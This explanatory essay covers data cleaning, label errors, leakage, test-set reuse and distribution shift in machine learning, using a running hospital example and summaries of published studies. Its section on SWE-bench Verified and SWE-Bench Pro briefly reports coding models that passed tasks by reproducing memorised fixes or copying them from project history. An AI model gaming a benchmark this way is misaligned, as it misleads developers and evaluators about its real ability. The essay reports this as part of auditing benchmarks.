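Most of the label errors were also artificial. Li, Rao and colleagues had only one dataset with real labelling mistakes, Clothing, so they flipped 5% of the labels in one or both classes of four others. Confident learning assumes exactly this kind of error. In 14 experiments on Clothing, it helped in 3 and hurt in 9, whereas correcting the labels by hand gave a better model than the best automatic method. One dataset is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the example of the small tumours.

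Newer cleaning programs use language models to repair values. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, note that the public test tables list familiar hospitals, films and breweries, so a model may repair a misspelt name using what it learned about the hospital in training. They replaced the names with invented ones. On the hospital table, the gap in repair performance between the original and invented names grew with model size across three versions of Qwen2.5. They found no sign that the models had memorised the table's rows, so general knowledge is the likelier explanation. Repairs to a company's records of little-known customers are therefore likely to be worse than the benchmarks suggest.

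### Cleaned data and uncleaned patients

Li, Rao and colleagues compared a model trained on cleaned data with one trained on the original data, and scored both on a cleaned test set, as is common practice. If cleaning removed or altered test cases, the test-set guarantee covers the cleaned distribution, but the patients the model will be used on still come from the original one.

Suppose the hospital diagnoses a disease from a blood test. In 98% of patients, the readings average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and a reading above 120 usually means disease. The other 2% have a harmless inherited condition that raises their readings to about 200, with the same standard deviation, and 90% of them don't have the disease.

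A common filter treats any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. Across all 10,000 patients, the mean is 102 and the standard deviation is 17.2, so the filter keeps readings between about 50 and 154. It deletes the 200 patients with the inherited condition and almost no one else. If the group were larger, the filter would delete a smaller share of it, because the group's readings would widen the spread. If 10% of patients had the condition, the upper limit would be 205 and about two thirds of the group would remain.

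The hospital filters its training file and its test file in this way. The resulting classifier reports disease for every reading above 120. On the 9,800 remaining test patients it is wrong 3% of the time, with a margin of 1.37 points, so its error should be at most 4.37%. In the clinic it is also wrong about nine in ten patients with the inherited condition, and its overall error is

0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 90% = 4.74%.

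That is outside the interval. A classifier trained on the unfiltered file could have learned a second cut-off at 150, which would reduce the error in the small group to 10% and the overall error to 3.14%. The two classifiers would get the same score on the filtered test set.

If the hospital records what share of cases it deleted, it can at least widen its bound. When a filter removes a share p of the cases and the error on the rest is e, the overall error is at most (1 − p)·e + p, reached if the classifier gets every removed case wrong. Here the wider bound is 0.98 × 4.37% + 2%, or 6.28%.

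Another solution is to make the cleaning part of the classifier. If the program fills gaps and merges spellings for each new patient the same way as in training, and the test starts from raw records, the guarantee covers the whole procedure, from raw record to diagnosis. Deleting records can't be part of the classifier, because the hospital must still diagnose those patients. Deletion is also risky when missing data are spread unevenly. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding incomplete rows, the default in many software libraries, can introduce bias between groups of people.

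### Filtering the web

Language model developers delete far more data. Much of their training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a strict filter may keep only 2% of it. With 98% of the data removed, the worst-case formula allows an error of 98% or more, so only experiments can show whether the filtering helps.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) set up a competition in which the model and the training procedure are fixed and only the data change. The pool contains 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the paper's own 416 experiments, the best filter was a simple classifier trained to separate clear answers and explanations from random web pages. Added to basic rules against spam and repetition, it raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With 7 billion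 parameters, this kind of classifier led to a score of 41.0 when its good examples were answers and explanations, but only 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Human ratings of quality did little to help find the text that improved the models.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) also trained models that differed only in their training data. Keeping only pages that a classifier rated as educational raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

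Removing duplicates gained almost nothing at first. Penedo and colleagues started with the newest of 96 crawls and worked backwards, deleting any text they had already seen, which removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. A model trained on the text they deleted from a 2013 crawl performed better than one trained on the text they kept. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online and turn up again in later crawls. Removing duplicates only within each crawl worked well.

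More recent comparisons mostly favour filtering too. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size. But *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve a model's results on such tasks without making it better at predicting the high-quality text that the filtered data was meant to resemble.

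These experiments all had a limited computing budget. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which data are best when computing power is no constraint. They trained increasingly large models for increasing lengths of time on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted held-out text better when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version. At 15 million parameters, models trained on most of the filtered versions stayed ahead. Even adding pages with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models.

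Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to learn good and bad text separately, while in a small model the two interfere. This separation works as long as the bad text doesn't change the right answer for the good text. Enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would still teach a model the wrong capital. Common Crawl seems to contain fairly little text like this. In a brief check on four exam subjects, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

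By one estimate, training on all of Common Crawl unfiltered would overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the estimated compute of the largest current training runs. The estimate is rough, since the largest experiment behind it used 10 billion tokens and the full pool has 240 trillion. Below that scale, filtering should still help, especially where text is scarce and budgets are small. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German language models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one.

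### What the filters remove

A good average score can hide losses on particular kinds of text. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) compared cleaned and raw web text on 18 benchmarks and found that raw text was better for some benchmarks that rely on informal language. Penedo and colleagues' educational filter made their model better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

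*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English typical of white Americans. By its counts, the list of banned words used to filter C4, a well-known training collection, removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. The 37% figure is only approximate, because the classifier makes many mistakes and native speakers found features of the language in fewer than half of the documents they checked. The list also removed some offensive text, as intended.

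*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) ran the quality filter developed for GPT-3 on high school newspapers, and the filter favoured those from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas.

Developers can easily mistake this kind of loss for success. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, treats some of the removed documents as confirmed to be of low quality because they are harder for language models to predict. But text in a rare dialect or on an unusual subject is also hard to predict, just as the 200 patients were far from the mean.

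### Data errors that surface late

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, East and West Africa and the United States who build AI systems for uses such as cancer detection, loans and protecting wildlife from poachers. They introduced the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem causes growing harm later on. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Cascades usually began early, when people were deciding what data to record and collecting it, and were hard to see until much later.

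The percentages come from the recollections of a small group working in demanding fields, so they may not apply to the whole industry. No later study of comparable scope seems to have checked whether practice has improved. The interviews do suggest why such errors last. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* points out that collecting data, labelling them and developing models are often jobs for different people on several teams, so the analyst who deleted 200 outliers may never meet the doctor whose patients get the wrong diagnosis.

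## Test sets that break the guarantee: mislabelled, leaked, dependent and reused data

The hospital's classifier disagreed with the recorded diagnosis on 500 of 10,000 test scans, a measured error of 5% with a margin of 1.36 points. That margin holds for new patients only if the labels are right, the classifier has had no access to the test scans, the scans are independent, and the hospital uses them to test only one finished classifier. If any of these conditions fails, the measured error may be too high, too low or far less certain than the margin indicates.

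### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose 3.3% of the test labels are wrong at random. By the formula for random noise, a classifier with a true error of 1.8% then has a measured error of

3.3% + (1 − 2 × 3.3%) × 1.8% = 5.0%.

The hospital would believe its classifier makes almost three times as many mistakes as it does, and the true error would lie well outside the interval of 3.64% to 6.36%.

Systematic labelling errors can instead make a classifier's measured error lower than its true error. Suppose the 3.3% of scans that are mislabelled show small tumours that the radiologists overlooked, and a second classifier misses them too. If it is also wrong on another 1.7% of scans, its true error is 5.0% but its measured error is 1.7%. A hospital that chose between the two classifiers by measured error would pick the worse one.

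Each wrong label can change the result for only one scan, so if 3.3% of the labels are wrong, they can shift the measured error by at most 3.3 points. Adding the sampling margin gives a total of 4.7 points. A larger test set reduces only the sampling margin.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They flagged suspicious labels with confident learning and showed each one to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, which happened for about half of the flagged labels. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick sketches. They confirmed 2,916 errors in the 50,000 validation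 images of ImageNet.

The program missed many errors. Experts checked a random sample of the ImageNet images it had not flagged and found problems with 16%, which puts the share of all ImageNet images with problems closer to 20%. However, more than half of the problem images in the sample fitted two labels equally well. Only 3.2% of the sampled images had a label that was clearly worse than the alternative.

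Correcting the errors left the overall ranking of 34 image networks unchanged. But on the images whose labels the workers corrected, the best networks by the original labels were among the worst by the new ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large networks had apparently learned the annotators' mistakes, as the hospital's second classifier did. The choice of images may have exaggerated the reversal, because a ResNet-50 network proposed the corrections, which probably favours networks with similar predictions. The corrected images make up only 2.9% of the test set. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that this share would have to reach 9% before ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

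### Errors in language model benchmarks

When a model scores 95% on an old benchmark, developers often blame the remaining 5% on faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on fifteen benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, such as one that begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

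Their sample of 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, contained 27 flawed ones. On most of the benchmarks, bad questions and answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. Cleaning SVAMP, another set of word problems, reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3.

The remaining errors were the models' own mistakes, and no model passed every benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 is a whole number. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but noisy labels can hide the same kind of failure in newer models. The cleaning method also misses a wrong answer key if every model agreed with it, because nobody inspected those questions.

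Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong answer keys in the pattern of results across models. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability. In the version used here, the probability that a model agrees with the key is

c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

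θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability therefore starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. If the key is right, strong models should nearly always agree with it, so d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, agreement should fall as ability rises. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag it if the second curve fits better.

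They applied this to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, answered by 114 models, and flagged 874. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. The language model GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements, so mistakes it shares with other strong models could distort the figures. The method can also flag a correctly labelled question if weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as a list for people to review.

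Some of the errors were in answers that benchmark builders had copied from older benchmarks without checking. On the flagged questions, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model that grades other models' answers), matched the suspect answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The answers may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark, but the results alone don't show which.

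### Leakage

Now suppose every label is right, but 3,000 of the 10,000 test scans are also in the training file. The classifier has memorised these, so all 500 of its mistakes are on the other 7,000 scans. Its error on new patients is about 7.1%, outside the interval around 5%.

Duplicates are one of eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish. They use the term for any false link between inputs and answers that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. In a hospital, the types might look like this:

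| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The hospital grades the classifier on its training scans |
| Joint preparation | It fills gaps in both files with averages taken over both |
| Joint selection of inputs | It keeps the measurements that best predict disease across both files |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in both files |
| Illegitimate inputs | A classifier for high blood pressure sees which patients take blood pressure drugs |
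| Test data from the past | The classifier trains on this year's scans and "predicts" last year's diagnoses |
| Dependence between the files | Different scans of the same patient are in both files |
| Biased sampling | The test file leaves out borderline cases |

The blood pressure example comes from a published study. Many patients take the drugs because a doctor has already diagnosed the condition, so the classifier has little left to predict. Holding back test data does not help, because the drug record reveals the diagnosis there too. Someone with medical knowledge has to notice that the drug record would be missing for a new patient.

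In their 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. The latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields, according to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. One review of machine learning in law found leakage in 156 of 171 papers, while a review of brain imaging found it in 18 of 122. The total of 648 does not show how common leakage is across science, because it covers only fields where someone has looked for it. According to *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, it is probably a vast underestimate. Publication in a leading journal does not rule out leakage. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak.

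Kapoor and Narayanan also examined leakage in civil war prediction. Several papers had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Of the 12 papers with complete code and data, four contained leaks, and these were the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. One had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two had reused a data set prepared this way, and one had used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

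After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it raised those of the complex models more, so a leak can change which method ranks first as well as inflate its score.

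One of the other papers shows that a small test set can establish little even without a leak. Its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's reported AUC was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and it was not significantly better than the competing models.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form on which researchers must justify their train-test split, their inputs and their choice of test data. *REFORMS*, a checklist from 19 researchers in several disciplines, also covers the rest of a study. Filling in either one can expose a careless mistake, but a reviewer cannot confirm the answers without the code and data.

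### Many scans from few patients

Suppose next that the 10,000 test scans come from 500 patients, 20 from each, and that none of these patients is in the training file. Scans of the same patient resemble each other. In the extreme case, the classifier gets all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, so after the first scan, the other 19 add no information about its accuracy.

Hoeffding's inequality still works if the hospital applies it to patients. It computes the share of wrong answers for each patient, which gives 500 independent numbers between 0 and 1. With n = 500, the margin is

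√( 3.689 / 1,000 ) = 6.1 percentage points.

A measured error of 5% is then compatible with a true error anywhere between 0 and 11.1%. This margin holds however strongly a patient's scans depend on each other. If the dependence is weak, the measured error is probably closer to the true error than the margin implies, but the hospital would have to estimate the dependence to know. To reduce the guaranteed margin, the hospital needs more patients, not more scans of the same 500.

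The problem is worse if the same patients appear in both the training and test files, because the score is then wrong on average as well as uncertain. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of scans from patients it trained on and 8% of scans from new patients. A test file with equal numbers of scans from the two groups gives an error rate of 5%, and adding scans in the same proportions only makes the hospital more confident in that figure. The hospital can fix this by putting all of a patient's scans in the same file. But if it will use the classifier only to follow patients already in the training file, it can legitimately test on their later scans.

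Such mistakes are common where data come in natural groups. In reviews on Princeton University's list, all 17 satellite imaging papers and 42 of 59 molecular biology papers had dependent training and test data. Proteins from the same family are alike, as are scans of the same patient, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Researchers can keep whole families, regions or periods together when they split the data, but only if they know which groups matter.

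### Using the same test set many times

Even a perfect test set loses some of its value with use. Suppose the hospital trains 1,000 classifiers, tests them all on the same 10,000 independent scans and keeps the one with the lowest error. As with the archers, part of the winner's score is probably luck. The finite-class bound allows for this, and with 1,000 candidates the margin becomes

√( ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / 20,000 ) = 2.3 percentage points.

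Even a million classifiers would raise the margin only to 3.0 points.

The calculation assumes that the hospital fixed all its candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, engineers look at a score, change the classifier and test again, which can do far more harm. Suppose they have 1,000 classifiers that answer by coin flip. On 10,000 test scans, each will be right about half the time, some slightly more and some slightly less. If the engineers reverse every answer of those below 50%, all the classifiers will score slightly above 50%, by 0.4 points on average. They can then have the classifiers vote on each scan. The small advantages add up, so the majority is right on about 60% of the test scans, but it is still right only 50% of the time on new patients.

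The margin for 1,000 candidates does not apply to the voting rule, which was not one of them, and the 10-point gap is more than four times that margin. The hospital built the rule from the candidates' scores, and each score revealed a little about the test labels.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout to limit this problem. A program keeps the test data hidden and compares each classifier's training score with its test score. If the two are close, it reports the training score, so the engineer learns almost nothing about the test data. If they are far apart, it reports the test score with random noise added, and it stops answering after doing this a fixed number of times. The guarantee draws on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a program reveals. If no single scan has much effect on the reported scores, an engineer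 cannot use them to fit the peculiarities of individual scans. In a simulation with random labels, ordinary reuse of a test set led to reported accuracies above 60%, while the reusable holdout correctly reported about 50%.

The available evidence shows surprisingly little overfitting of this kind in practice. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on one part of the test data. A second part, used only once, decides the winner. The two sets of scores mostly agreed. Image models have also kept largely the same ranking on newly collected versions of standard tests. Horia Mania and colleagues offered an explanation the same year. Competing image models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them is more like testing a much smaller number of different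 ones.

That evidence is about people who tuned their models to a test score. It does not cover language models whose training data may have included the test questions and answers, as Qwen's apparently did for many of the MATH-500 problems.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

From 2024 to early 2026, AI companies commonly reported their models' programming ability using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 public Python software projects. Each task gives the model a description of a problem and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. The model writes its own fix, which must pass hidden tests from the project. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three experts reviewed each task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors, but now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

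By early 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With 500 independent tasks, the margin around a single score is 6.1 points, about as large as this gain. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but tasks from the same project are not independent.

OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description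 had left out.

The audit also found that the models' training data had included some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. All three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

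Tests that reject good work lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but these errors need not cancel out because they affect different models differently. If the 82 flawed tasks reject every solution written from the description alone, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes would score 83.6%. Only memory or lucky guesses could raise a score above that. Even below 83.6%, a model that remembers the fixes has an advantage over a better programmer that does not.

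Some of the tests were also too lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The review covered 95 of the 500 tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer signs of leaked answers. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 of its tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the required feature. The tests for one task came from a buggy version of the software, so a model had to reproduce the bug to pass.

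OpenAI later audited the successor benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, about a quarter of the tasks had faults other than lenient tests, such as hidden requirements or misleading descriptions. If those tasks had rejected every solution that followed the description, a model could have scored much above 75% only by guessing or remembering what the tests required.

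According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models copied the fix from the project's recorded history. After Artificial Analysis replaced the test, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8, at 73. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before a model starts work, but this cannot remove what the model learned in training.

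OpenAI named no replacement, but called for new tests written by experienced programmers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) partly meets this request by using grading criteria from maintainers of open-source projects. The best model scored 45.5% on it at launch. Cognition sells its own coding agent, so an independent audit would be useful here too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score would exclude the 82 tasks on which remembering the original fix may be the surest way to pass.

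## Distribution shift: what theory can and cannot promise

Suppose the hospital has repaired its test set of 10,000 scans, so it can trust the measured error of 5%, with a margin of 1.36 percentage points. The classifier can still do much worse next year if the mix of scans changes.

An average of 5% can hide a large difference between groups. Say that 90% of the test scans come from the hospital's fixed scanner, where the classifier errs on 2%, and 10% come from a portable one, where it errs on 32%:

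0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%.

The hospital then buys more portable scanners, and the mix becomes even:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 32% = 17%.

The classifier and its accuracy on each kind of scan have not changed. The original guarantee still holds, because it covered only the 90:10 mix.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) shows that the rise in error from this kind of change is exactly the change in a group's share times the difference between the two groups' errors, here 0.4 × 30 points = 12 points. If the hospital knows the new mix, it can issue a new guarantee. The margin is 1.4 points for the 9,000 fixed scans and 4.3 points for the 1,000 portable scans, so with probability at least 90% the error on an even mix is between 14.1% and 19.9%.

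Few organisations know the future mix of groups. Poudel applied the formula to 25 years of stock index data, with calm and crisis periods as the two groups. When he used the share of crisis days that followed the training period, the formula tracked the gaps between training and later error fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Estimates made from the training period alone showed no significant correlation with the gaps.

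### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be a scan and Y its correct diagnosis. The probability of a pair splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

P(Y|X) is the probability of a diagnosis given the scan, and P(X|Y) is the probability of a scan given the diagnosis. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describe three simple kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor and leaves its partner alone:

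| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | The hospital makes more portable scans |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Tumours become more common but look the same |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | Doctors adopt a wider definition of "tumour" |

Label shift can reverse the best answer for a scan. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90% of scans with a tumour and 5% of scans without one. If 2% of patients have tumours, a patient with the shadow has a 27% chance of having a tumour, so "clear" is the better guess. If the hospital becomes a referral centre where 20% of patients have tumours, that chance rises to 82%. If the hospital knows the new frequency, it can correct for the shift without new scans by retraining with each tumour scan counted 10 times (20% over 2%) and each clear scan 0.82 times (80% over 98%).

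Concept shift is harder to notice. A program that monitors incoming scans can detect a change in P(X), but pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged. Kouw and Loog point out that adapting to concept shift requires labelled examples from the new setting. Real changes often combine several kinds of shift, and learning may then be impossible unless the old and new settings are related in some other way.

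### A bound on the error in the new setting

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known guarantee for a changed distribution. The guarantee covers a classifier trained on labelled cases from an old setting, the source, and used in a new one, the target, from which the hospital has only unlabelled scans. It does not assume any particular kind of shift.

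Let S(h) and T(h) be the error of a rule h in the source and in the target, and let S(h, h′) and T(h, h′) be the probability in each that rules h and h′ give different answers. Let g be the rule in the class with the smallest combined error, λ = S(g) + T(g). The proof has three steps.

Whenever h is wrong about a target scan, either g is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. Therefore

T(h) ≤ T(g) + T(h, g).

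The second step moves the disagreement from the target to the source. Consider every pair of rules in the class, and find the pair whose rate of disagreement differs most between the two settings. The divergence d is defined as twice that difference, so

T(h, g) ≤ S(h, g) + ½d.

Finally, h and g can disagree on a source scan only if at least one of them is wrong, so S(h, g) ≤ S(h) + S(g). Putting the three together gives

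T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + λ.

The bound is usable because it relies on disagreements between rules, which engineers can check without knowing the correct diagnosis. Unlabelled scans from both settings are therefore enough to estimate d. In practice, they mark the old scans 0 and the new ones 1 and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If the best such classifier errs on a share a of the old scans and a share b of the new ones, half the divergence is 1 − a − b.

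With two scanners, the best way to tell new scans from old ones is to guess that portable scans are new and fixed scans are old. This guess is wrong for 10% of the old scans and 50% of the new ones, so half the divergence is 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The bound on the error is therefore 5% + 40% + λ, or at least 45%, while the real error is 17%. The bound is loose because it must hold for every classifier in the class, including one that gets every additional portable scan wrong.

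Sampling error makes it looser. With m unlabelled scans from each setting and a class of VC dimension v, the theorem adds

4 · √( (2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ).

For linear rules on ten measurements, v is 11. With 10,000 scans from each setting and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 60 percentage points, and with a million from each it is still about 7. Finding the best classifier for telling old scans from new ones usually takes too much computation, so engineers use a worse one, which makes the divergence look smaller than it is.

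A richer model class is more likely to contain a rule that works in both settings, which lowers λ, but it can also separate the settings better, which raises d. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rise in d with two mixed clouds of points that a linear classifier could not tell apart but a nonlinear one could.

The hospital cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data, because λ depends on the correct diagnoses in the new setting. If it paid radiologists to label 1,000 new scans, it could estimate λ, but it could also test its classifier on them directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, that test would give the error to within 4.3 percentage points, without d or λ. The adaptation bound is therefore more useful for explaining what adaptation depends on than for certifying a particular classifier.

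Training can also include labelled scans from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues analyse an algorithm that minimises a weighted average of the error on many old examples and the error on a few new ones. They calculate that it is best to ignore the old examples once there are more than v/A² new ones, where A is roughly ½d + λ. With v = 11 and A = 0.4, the threshold is about 70 new scans. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

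### Why both extra terms are necessary

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that without labels from the new setting, a small divergence d or a small λ alone is not enough to guarantee low error. This holds even under covariate shift, where the correct diagnosis for each input stays the same. In either case, for any algorithm and any number of examples, there is a problem on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more.

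A blood test with readings from 1 to 2,000 shows how this can happen when the divergence is small. The model class contains every rule of the form "disease above a cut-off". At the old hospital, all readings are odd numbers, equally likely, and every patient is healthy. At the new one, all readings are even numbers. Any range of readings contains almost the same share of patients at both hospitals, so half the divergence is 0.001.

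Suppose every patient at the new hospital is healthy in one possible world and ill in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no reading occurs at both hospitals and so no reading has changed its diagnosis. The algorithm also receives the same data in both, with odd readings labelled "healthy" and even readings unlabelled. Any answer it gives for an even reading is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. In at least one world, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of misdiagnosing at least half of the new hospital's patients.

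In the first world, a cut-off above 2,000 is right for everyone, so λ is zero. In the second, no cut-off does well at both hospitals, and λ is 0.999. Since the data are identical in both worlds, the example also proves that λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data.

The other theorem, where the missing condition is a small divergence, can be illustrated by changing the readings. Suppose the old hospital's patients are all healthy and have readings below 100, while everyone at the new hospital has a reading between 200 and 300. A cut-off at 150 is perfect at both hospitals if the new patients are all ill, and a cut-off at 400 is perfect at both if they are all healthy. λ is zero in either case, but a learner cannot tell from the old data which cut-off to use.

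The split into odd and even readings is artificial, but real scans present the same problem because two scans are almost never identical. The old and new files therefore share no inputs, and covariate shift by itself implies nothing about the new diagnoses. An engineer has to add an assumption, for instance that similar scans usually have the same diagnosis. The theorems also hold if the old hospital sees even readings very rarely. If one patient in a million had an even reading, a file of 10,000 patients would have only a 1% chance of containing one.

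If d and λ are both small, the bound guarantees a low error for any rule that does well on the old data, whether or not covariate shift holds. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under stronger assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect rule for the new setting, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some cases, though, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new setting, which are usually easy to collect.

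### Importance weighting

Covariate shift does lead to a practical correction if the old data include every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. The hospital counts each old scan in proportion to how much more common that kind of scan has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

The weight of a fixed scan is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and that of a portable scan is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Applied to the test results, the weights give the right error for the new mix:

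0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 32% = 17%.

In training, a mistake on a portable scan now counts nine times as much as one on a fixed scan, which pushes the algorithm towards rules that handle portable scans better.

The correction makes the data less informative, because half of the total weight now rests on 1,000 scans. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

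10,000² / (9,000 × 0.56² + 1,000 × 5²) ≈ 3,600.

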